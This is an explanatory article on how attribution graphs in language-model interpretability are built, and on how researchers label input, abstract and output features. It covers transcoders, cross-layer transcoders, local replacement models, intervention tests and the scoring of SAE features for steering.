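# Input, abstract and output features in attribution graphs of language models

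## How an attribution graph is built from features

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes run from the words of the prompt, through units called features, to the words the model might produce next. Researchers extract features from the model's internal activity, and these often correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas or the last digit of a sum. The lines between nodes show how much each one raised or lowered the next. Attribution graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains the behaviour of neural networks from their internal computations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave them their present form in *Circuit Tracing*.

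Researchers sort the features in these graphs into input, output and abstract features. An input feature is active on particular words or phrases, an output feature makes particular words more likely to come next, and an abstract feature responds to a property of the text that belongs to no single word. Researchers label a feature by what activates it and what it changes once active, and how the graph is built determines how they measure both.

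### The model underneath

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token in a text. Tokens are the words, word fragments and special characters that software splits the text into. The model converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. It then passes the vector at each token position through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, one can therefore split the stream at any depth into the separate contributions of the embedding and of each earlier layer.

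Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current token and the tokens before it, called the attention pattern, and uses them to copy transformed information from those positions into the current one. The MLP works within a single position. It computes the activations of many neurons from the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to them, and adds a weighted combination of the results to the stream. Before either component reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the stream's vector by a measure of its size.

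The unembedding comes after the last layer and is a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has a raw score, called its logit, which is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. The model converts the logits into probabilities, and tokens with higher logits are more likely.

### From neurons to features

A model's neurons are hard to use as the parts of a diagram because most are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *circuit-tracer* that neurons are also seldom exactly zero, which makes it hard to say when one is "on".

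The case against using neurons is weaker than it once looked. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how easily the texts that activate one unit can be distinguished from those that activate other units. Neurons in the open model Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as learned features at their strongest activations, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably when the sample covered the full range of activation. A neuron may therefore be fairly easy to interpret when it activates most strongly, but less clear at weaker activations.

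Most work on attribution graphs replaces neurons with a sparse dictionary. This is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, without altering the model itself. Hanna and colleagues give one pair of equations that covers the common types:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is a vector of activations from the model, and z holds each feature's activation. The function f sets negative or small values to zero. The list z is much longer than h, often 32 times as long or more. Training pushes ĥ close to some target vector while keeping all but a few entries of z at zero. Each feature has its own row of W_enc, the encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and its own column of W_dec, the decoder vector, which determines what the feature writes. Because these vectors are separate, a feature can respond to one thing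 and write another.

Dictionaries differ in where h and the target come from. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they are the same vector at the same place in the model, so the dictionary describes what the model represents at that point but not how an MLP turns one representation into the next. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that to connect an SAE feature below an MLP to one above it, a researcher has to trace the connection through all the neurons in between, and its strength changes with every input.

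A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP's computation, taking the MLP's input as h and its output as the target. Within one token position, the contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is then the product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt. The second is the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, which is the same for every prompt. Transcoder features seem to be no less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each type from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Some of this interpretability may come from the MLP's own neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features whose encoder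 and decoder both match a single neuron account for roughly half of the active features in late layers.

A separate transcoder for each layer has a drawback of its own. A concept that stays in the residual stream for many layers tends to turn up as a new feature in each of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit in which a model combines two concepts into a third. Dictionaries trained layer by layer would need 13 features to describe it, and an ideal dictionary spanning the layers would need three. One of the designs they tried is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and Ameisen and colleagues later built their graphs on it. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x^ℓ for the residual stream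 at layer ℓ, the feature activations at that layer are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of every layer so far write there:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent.

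Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders. In a comparison on an 18-layer research model, the average path from prompt to output took 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. However, the original model may actually carry out some of the steps that the CLT skips.

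### Building the graph for one prompt

Replacing the outputs of the model's MLPs with a trained CLT's estimates gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their best one for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded the tokens that the original predicted most confidently. Small errors compound from layer to layer, and a model that matches the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

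Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which holds for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and treat these as constants. Then, at every layer and token position, they compute the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate, and add it back as a fixed error term. On this prompt, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. This match does not prove that the two models would respond alike to a change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one input but diverges from it elsewhere.

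Freezing removes every nonlinearity except the thresholds of the features themselves. Between one feature and the next there remain only additions and multiplications by constants, so the direct effect of one on the other has an exact value. The graph records these effects among four types of node:

- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position. A feature that is active on two tokens appears twice.
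- Error nodes, which hold the error terms. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.
- Output nodes, which stand for the logits of likely next tokens. The software of Hanna and colleagues includes enough of them to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a limit of ten.

An edge runs from a source s to a target t. Where the source is a feature, the weight of the edge is

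A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The first factor, a_s, is the source's activation on this prompt. The second, w(s→t), is how much the target's input rises per unit of source activation. It is the sum over all linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes go directly through the residual stream. Others pass through attention heads and are multiplied by the frozen attention weights, so the same pair of features can have a different w on another prompt. When the target is a logit, the token's unembedding vector, minus the average over the vocabulary, replaces the encoder vector.

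In a made-up example, suppose the source and target are at the same token position, no attention is involved, the normalisation denominator is 1, and the residual stream has only two dimensions. If the source's decoder vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the target's encoder vector is (0.4, 0.5), their dot product is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5, so w is 0.3. If the source has activation 2, the edge is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

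The sum of a target's incoming edges is its pre-activation, the value to which the model applies the threshold. (Some transcoders also add a constant bias.) Suppose the target in the example also receives 0.5 from a token embedding, −0.2 from a second feature and 0.1 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. With a threshold of 0.7, the feature is active at 1.0. Without the source, the sum falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, and the activation drops to zero. Removing the source therefore lowers the activation by 1.0, although its edge contributes only 0.6 to the pre-activation. Edges divide up the pre-activation exactly, but an edge's value can differ from the effect of removing its source.

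An edge that passes through attention shows that information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention head moved it. This omission and the error nodes both affect some categories of feature more than others.

### Pruning and grouping

A raw graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence, which is the total strength of all paths, direct or indirect, from a node to the output. They keep the smallest set of nodes that together hold about 80 per cent of the influence, then the edges that hold about 98 per cent of the influence in the reduced graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt that asks the model to complete the acronym of the invented "International Advanced Security Group", the default node threshold leaves 55 nodes, and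 a looser threshold of 95 per cent leaves 236.

Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, but the ranking has better support. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did.

Even 55 nodes are hard to take in, and many of them have nearly the same function. For example, the model completes another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital" in this prompt. They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but these differences don't matter here because the acronym needs only the initial D. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers merge such features into a single unit called a supernode.

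Grouping features into supernodes is manual and takes some judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or by their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Membership can be loose. For example, the supernode for Michael Jordan, in a graph for a question about his sport, includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The features in a supernode therefore play the same part on the prompt being studied, but they may not on another prompt.

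### Reading and testing a feature

To name a feature, researchers usually look at two displays. One shows the passages from a large body of text on which the feature is most active. The other shows its direct logit effect, which is how much it promotes or suppresses each token through the residual stream and the unembedding alone. Researchers compute this effect by taking the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with each token's unembedding vector, then list the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The direct logit effect doesn't depend on a prompt, whereas the feature's edge to a logit in a particular graph scales with the feature's activation and also includes paths through attention. Ameisen and colleagues find the list more informative for features in late layers. A feature in an early layer may affect the output mostly by activating other features, and the direct logit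 effect doesn't include these indirect effects.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so any claim about the original model must be tested by experiment on the original model. Researchers change a feature's activation while the original model runs, add the resulting change in the feature's output to the MLP's output, and observe the downstream effects. Ablation sets the activation to zero, while steering sets it to another value, such as its usual level multiplied by five or by −1. Ablation is often too weak to change the model's answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so researchers commonly use negative values.

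*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers steered the Dallas features negatively, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

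A CLT feature writes to many layers, so an intervention that simply adds its output at each one could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, which they call constrained patching. They also freeze the attention patterns. Under these conditions, a feature's effect on its immediate neighbours is close to guaranteed to match the graph, because it repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. A match there is therefore weak evidence for the graph. The neighbours' effects on other features, and above all on the model's answer, are a stronger test. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers above the change and much worse many layers above it.

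Interventions can also separate a feature's direct effect from its total effect. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models from the open Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Features for the planned word were already active at that point, and setting them to zero lowered the probability of "an". The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen repeated the ablation with the model's other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Much of the planning features' influence evidently ran through later features that promote the article, and a list of the tokens they promote directly would have missed most of this indirect influence.

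Outside researchers can run the whole procedure on open models. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues computes, prunes and displays graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. On the website Neuronpedia, users can view the same graphs and steer single nodes and supernodes.

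## What input, abstract and output features are

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues find input and output features the easiest to label. An input feature activates on specific tokens or on a category of closely related tokens, and an output feature promotes such tokens as the continuation of the text. Input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones. The remaining features are common in the middle layers, and when discussing labelling, the paper describes them only as more abstract and harder to label.

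When they assess quality, they use a longer list of five types, which they call very coarse:

| Type | What the label describes | Where such features occur | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Specific tokens or phrases, or other low-level properties of the text | Most features in early layers, and some in middle and late layers | Active on "digital" and "digitize" |
| Abstract | A more abstract property of the context | Middle and late layers | Active on text about the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals |
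| Function | An operation that the feature performs | Mostly middle and late layers | "add 9" |
| Output | The tokens, or category of tokens, that the feature promotes | Common in late layers | "say a capital", which promotes the names of US state capitals |
| Polysemantic | Several unrelated things that activate the feature | Especially early layers | Active on "rhythm" and on Michael Jordan |

These types overlap because they are defined by different criteria. Input and abstract features differ in how concrete their triggers are. An output feature is defined by its effects, and a function feature by the relation between what activates it and what it causes. "Polysemantic" means only that the activating texts have nothing in common. The output feature "say a capital", for instance, is active where the text is about to name a state capital. This is a fairly abstract property of the context,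 so the feature would also fit the abstract type.

### The read side and the write side

Every feature has a read side and a write side. The read side consists of the encoder vector and the contexts that activate the feature. The write side consists of the decoder vectors and the changes they cause downstream. An input feature can affect later features as strongly as any other feature does. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a "digital" feature in layer 1 has the strongest edge into a layer-15 feature that promotes "DA". Researchers call it a "digital" feature because one word describes the texts that activate it, while its effects are spread over many later features. A "say a capital" feature is named for the tokens it promotes because they are easier to describe than the contexts that activate it. A type label therefore shows which side of a feature is easier to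 describe, and the other side may matter just as much in the model's computation.

The idea of pairing an input pattern with an output is older than attribution graphs. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP has almost the same form as a type of memory network that stores pairs of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, one can write its output as

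MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

where x is the MLP's input, f is the nonlinear function, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. They conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the input, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follow the pattern. A transcoder has the same form, with encoder vectors as keys and decoder vectors as values. The parallel is looser for the values, since much of a decoder vector's effect may be on other features rather than on tokens. Only when the direct effect on tokens is the clearest thing about a feature does it make sense to call it an output feature.

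For some units, what activates them and how they affect the output are equally easy to describe. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists a neuron that is active on "Massachusetts" and promotes "Institute", presumably because of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another neuron's incoming weights match "YouTube" most strongly, while its outgoing weights suppress "YouTube" and promote "views", "channels" and forms of "subscribe". The same can be true of a transcoder feature. "Massachusetts" and "say Institute" would both be correct labels for a feature that behaved like the first neuron, so a researcher who wants every feature in exactly one category has to choose by convention. The choice also depends on how the categories are defined. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses a narrower definition of an input feature, in which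 the tokens that the feature promotes should match the tokens that activate it, so the YouTube neuron would not qualify.

### Layers and the leftover category

The feature types line up with layer fairly well, but layer isn't part of any of the definitions, and there are exceptions even within one graph. In the acronym graph, which comes from the 18-layer research model, a feature labelled as active on "digital" in compound nouns is in layer 9, halfway up. Another feature has the label "about to say something in all caps", which reads like an output label, but it is in layer 1. Features for the start of an acronym, a property that no single letter or word has, appear from layer 2 onwards.

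There are reasons to expect a rough ordering all the same. A language model starts from tokens and has to end with a prediction about tokens, so whatever is furthest from both should tend to lie in between. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers from language models, or swapped their order, and watched how the predictions changed. They proposed that models share four stages:

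- Detokenization, in which the model combines word fragments into representations of whole words.
- Feature engineering, in which the model builds up features that depend on the context. It makes little progress towards the next token during this stage, although researchers can read more and more information out of its activations.
- Prediction ensembling, in which many components together turn these features into plausible next tokens.
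- Residual sharpening, in which the model removes features that only add noise to the prediction.

Input, abstract and output features correspond loosely to detokenization, feature engineering and prediction ensembling, which are stages hypothesized by Lad and colleagues. Those stages describe layers, however, and a single layer can contain features of all three types.

An input feature can depend on several tokens, even in a very early layer. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the detokenization of English words in the open model Llama2-7B and found that it takes place in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments of a word to the last one, and the MLP combines this signal with the last fragment's own embedding. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in layer 1 of their research model that responds to the pair "Michael Jordan". It is an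 input feature by their definition, which allows for phrases, but its activation on "Jordan" depends on the word before.

Residual sharpening has no obvious counterpart among the three types. Lad and colleagues report that more neurons suppress tokens than promote them at this stage, but output features are defined only in terms of promotion. Ameisen and colleagues found a suppressing feature that is active on the first letter of various uppercase strings that don't seem to be acronyms. Its most suppressed tokens look like parts of acronyms. The researchers tentatively labelled it as suppressing acronyms and listed it among the abstract features.

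That placement is typical, because the abstract category takes in whatever doesn't fit elsewhere, even though the five-type list defines it positively, as features that represent an abstract property of the context. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe the features in a graph using the three-way scheme. Their instructions define abstract features as "neither cleanly input nor output". Under this definition, the size of the category depends on how strict the tests for the other two are. If a researcher requires a very clear list of promoted tokens before calling something an output feature, more features will count as abstract, even though the model hasn't changed. A high proportion of abstract features in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons abstractly, unless someone has also checked what those features respond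 to.

### Types, roles and nodes

A feature's type summarises its behaviour over a large body of text, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. In a 2025 review of the method on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. For instance, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Likewise, a graph shows what a feature contributed on one prompt, which may reflect a small part of what the feature responds to in general, or be something its label does not suggest.

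Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has several basketball features, one of which they label "discussing basketball". The texts that activate it range from a patent for an adjustable basketball goal to film dialogue about tickets for a game, so over all text it looks like an abstract feature. But it sits late in the model, with inputs from as far up as layer 14 of 18, and it has direct edges to the logits. The basketball features as a group raise "basketball", but this feature's own edge to "basketball" is slightly negative, at −0.012. Its edges to "football" (−0.045), hockey, soccer, tennis and golf are more negative. Its direct contribution on this prompt is to hold down the other sports, which neither "abstract" nor "say basketball" would convey.

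The terms "input" and "output" can also be confusing because they have other meanings in attribution graphs. Input, abstract and output features are all feature nodes, which are distinct from the graph's embedding, error and output nodes. For example, an output feature that promotes "Austin" is a different node from the logit for "Austin", and the graph may contain an edge from the feature to the logit.

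The graph viewer uses the terms in another way. When a user selects a node, "Input Features" lists the nodes with edges into it, and "Output Features" lists the nodes it has edges to. Some of the listed nodes aren't features. For the layer-15 feature that promotes "DA" in the acronym graph, the "Input Features" list starts with the layer-1 "digital" feature, whose edge is 0.098. Further down are an error node (0.071), an output feature that promotes tokens starting with D (0.054) and the embedding of "Digital" (0.006). The "Output Features" list includes the logit for "dag".

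### Labelling a feature by hand

A person labelling a feature can look at the texts that activate it most strongly, its direct effect on the logits, and its neighbours in the graph. Each kind of evidence helps more for some features than for others, as three features from the acronym example show.

The early feature, "digital", activates strongly on "digital" and on similar words such as "digitize", but not on other words, which is enough to label it as an input feature. Its direct logit effect is less useful this early in the model, but its edges to features for saying D show its role on this prompt, which the texts it activates on do not show. Other input features activate on a more mixed set of tokens. One in Claude 3.5 Haiku activates on tokens that end in the digit 6, but also on "six" and "June".

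A feature typical of the middle layers is active on the first one or two letters of an unfinished acronym after an opening bracket. The letters and acronyms vary, so no list of tokens describes the feature, and Ameisen and colleagues label it as continuing an acronym in general. A related feature is harder to classify. It is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D, and many of the tokens it promotes, though not all, have D as their second letter. They label it "say _D", with the underscore standing for the first letter. They don't consider the exceptions a serious objection, since the direct logit effect leaves out indirect effects. The label is reasonable, but it needs support from both the texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes.

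The late feature is active on several tokens, and in every example the next token is "dag". The token it promotes most is also "dag", followed by "dog" and "nog". Ameisen and colleagues therefore label it "say dag". The example texts have little to do with acronyms and include Aquadag (a conductive coating), the Museum Mesdag in The Hague and the Riksdag (the Swedish parliament). The feature helps to complete the acronym "DAG" because the model's tokenizer writes capitals as a special marker followed by lower-case text, so the acronym and the Dutch and Swedish words end in the same token.

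An output feature labelled "say X" makes X more likely, but the text may continue differently, and the model may produce X without the feature being active. Another output feature, for example, promotes the names of sports, which becomes clear once one recognizes the promoted token "lac" as the beginning of "lacrosse". This feature is often active where the name of a sport could plausibly come next but a different word follows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a feature labelled "say during" would cover only some of the contexts in which the model produces that word.

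Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable. Patel and colleagues estimate that labelling a full graph by hand, including grouping features into supernodes, takes one to two hours. To automate this, they wrote down rules that a human labeller might apply without stating them. They give GPT-5 mini texts that activate a feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and instruct it to treat the texts as the main evidence and use the tokens only when they form a clear pattern. If the feature is active on content words, the label should name the concept. If it is active on prepositions, articles or punctuation just before the concept appears, the label should be "say" followed by the concept. In unclear cases the model should leave out "say", because Patel and colleagues regard it as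 the stronger claim.

These rules are sensible defaults, but they favour the read side. They would probably label the neuron that is active on "Massachusetts" and promotes "Institute" as "Massachusetts", since that is a content word, and the label would omit the neuron's effect. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues raise a broader objection, which also applies to human labellers. Activating texts and direct logit effects both describe a feature at the token where it is active, so they can miss its dependence on much earlier tokens or its influence on much later ones. Arora and colleagues call this locality bias, and address it by calculating how much each prompt token contributes to a feature's activation and how much the feature contributes to each output logit.

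Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence of how often labels go wrong, because researchers can list every case. After labelling Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features from ordinary texts, Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted which problems activated each feature and found many mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, because the numbers that followed it in the texts ended in 5. It was in fact active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 43, where the feature should stay inactive. They had labelled the feature by what came after it, when what activated it gave a better description. Patel and colleagues' automatic labels were also too coarse to capture the structure of addition. Nobody can list every case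 for a feature that responds to harmful requests or unfamiliar names, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to notice.

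## Measuring whether a feature follows the input or drives the output

Hand labels depend on a person's judgement of which side of a feature is easier to describe. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replaced that judgement with two scores that can be computed automatically for any SAE feature. Researchers had usually chosen features for steering by reading the texts that activate them, but the steering often worked poorly. Arad et al. suspected that many of these features respond to a concept in the prompt without making the model write about it.

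### The two scores

Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most, which is the top of its direct logit effect. The input score is the share of the feature's activating tokens that are on this list. Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each where it is most active. If T stands for these tokens and ℓ for the list, the score is

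S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

Suppose a feature's list contains "apple" and "apples" but not "pie". In 20 sentences, the feature is most active on "apple" 12 times, on "apples" three times and on "pie" five times. Its input score is 15/20, or 0.75.

The output score requires an experiment. The model first runs on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and then runs on it again with the feature amplified. Amplifying means adding 10 times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. If that activation is 30, the feature under test gains 300. In each run, Arad and colleagues find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token, and compute

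P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the difference between the runs:

S_out = P(amplified) − P(original)

In a made-up example with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the best listed token in the original run ranks 400th with a probability of 0.0001, so P is 0.6 × 0.0001, or 0.00006. In the amplified run, a listed token ranks first with a probability of 0.6, so P is 0.999 × 0.6, or about 0.599. The output score is also about 0.599. On a neutral prompt the original P is nearly always this small, so Arad and colleagues can skip the original run. The amplified run takes about six seconds per feature.

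The rank factor makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2, the family of open Google models used in the study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even for a token ranked 1,000th, the rank factor lowers the score by less than 1 per cent. The output score is therefore close to the probability of a single token, which puts features with many target words at a disadvantage. If amplifying a feature gave each of its 20 tokens a probability of 0.05, those tokens would together have all of the probability, but the score would be only about 0.05. For this reason alone, a feature like "say a capital", which promotes the names of many cities, could score well below "say dag".

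Two features illustrate the extremes of these scores. Feature 9508 in layer 8 has an input score of 0.822, which is what 37 matches in 45 sentences would give, and an output score of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The top tokens on its list are all spellings of "primary", and it activates on the same word. Arad and colleagues used the feature to steer the model's continuation of "She saw a". Weak steering changed nothing, medium steering produced a sentence about a teacher, and strong steering produced "school" repeatedly. Feature 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and none of the tokens that activate it are on the list. Steering with this feature at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Stronger steering made it repeat "hair".

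Arad and colleagues say the "primary" feature fails to steer in any meaningful way. But at high strength, it makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary". Its output score is low because the words that follow "primary" are mostly different from the feature's top tokens. A near-zero output score shows that a feature doesn't promote its own top tokens on the test prompt, but the feature may still affect the output in other ways.

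### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B (2,600 and 4,200 features in total). The features came from public SAEs of the residual stream with about 16,000 features each. In the first half of the layers, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fall to near zero and output scores rise. Both scores are low in the layers between, where Arad and colleagues suggest features play intermediate roles. This order fits the stages of inference that Lad and colleagues proposed.

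The high input scores in the first layers are somewhat surprising, because the direct logit effect is usually hard to interpret there. Arad and colleagues point out that many early features do have a coherent list of top tokens, probably because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens. An early SAE feature for the word "primary" helps reconstruct a residual stream that still contains the embedding of "primary". Its decoder vector will therefore resemble that embedding, which puts "primary" at the top of the list. This resemblance is less likely for a transcoder feature, which reproduces only what the MLP adds to the stream. Transcoder features that are active on single words could thus have much lower input scores. Arad and colleagues tested only residual-stream SAEs, so their layer profile may not hold for attribution graphs.

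Few features score high on both measures, and those that do behave oddly in steering. Feature 6820 in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Its top token is "contact", but steering with it produces "lenses", which is further down its list of tokens. Similarly, a feature whose top token is "missions" produces "statement". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often accompany their top token, whatever their output score. These hybrids appear to work like the "primary" feature, by making the model continue as if a certain word had just occurred. They get an output score because a word that often accompanies the top token is also on the list.

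### Whether the output score finds features that steer

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 neutral openings such as "She saw a". They tried 12 strengths, generated up to 20 tokens each time and counted how many were on the feature's list. For each feature they kept the strength that best balanced this count against fluency. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features that scored below 0.01 cut about 60 per cent of them and raised the average by around 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Depth explains some of the gain, since features from the later layers already averaged about 0.8 without a filter.

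This test is nearly circular, because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is more independent. It pairs SAE features with concepts described in words, and a language model gives each steered response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated zero on any of them scores zero overall. The table gives results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. LoRA fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

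| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement for their filtered features over the figures that AxBench first reported. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement came from the rerun, which scored higher than the original even without the filter. They suggest that the rerun may have used different instructions, or that ratings by an outside language model are unstable. The filter also drops every concept whose feature scores too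 low, whereas the other methods had to steer towards all the concepts. The output score clearly helps, but the table makes SAEs look closer to the supervised methods than they are.

Later work has found better filters. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, select features by how much amplifying them changes the sharpness of the model's predictions. They measure sharpness by the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens,

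C_k = −(1/k) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

and keep the features that change C_k most in either direction. This measure ignores the feature's own list of tokens. Even so, features chosen this way had steering scores 52.52 per cent higher, on average over three models, than features chosen by output score. A feature can evidently be useful for steering without pushing the model towards the tokens that its decoder vector promotes.

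Wang and colleagues also trained 90 SAEs and compared how well each one steered with how well a language model could describe what activates its features. The rank correlation was weak, at about 0.3, and disappeared once they selected the features that steer best. This supports the view that what activates a feature is a poor guide to how it affects the output.

In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, Jørgensen and Hansen found that accurately labelled features chosen almost entirely by what activates them did steer the model towards the labelled topic. They matched SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. A feature received the tag "baseball", for example, if its activity predicted well which posts had that tag. They then discarded features with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench, features from several of the forums steered about as well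 as LoRA, and removing the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly. Some of the poor results that Arad and colleagues attributed to choosing input features may therefore have been due to bad labels. But the test covered only tags with at least 50 posts, and popular topics may be easier to steer towards than most concepts.

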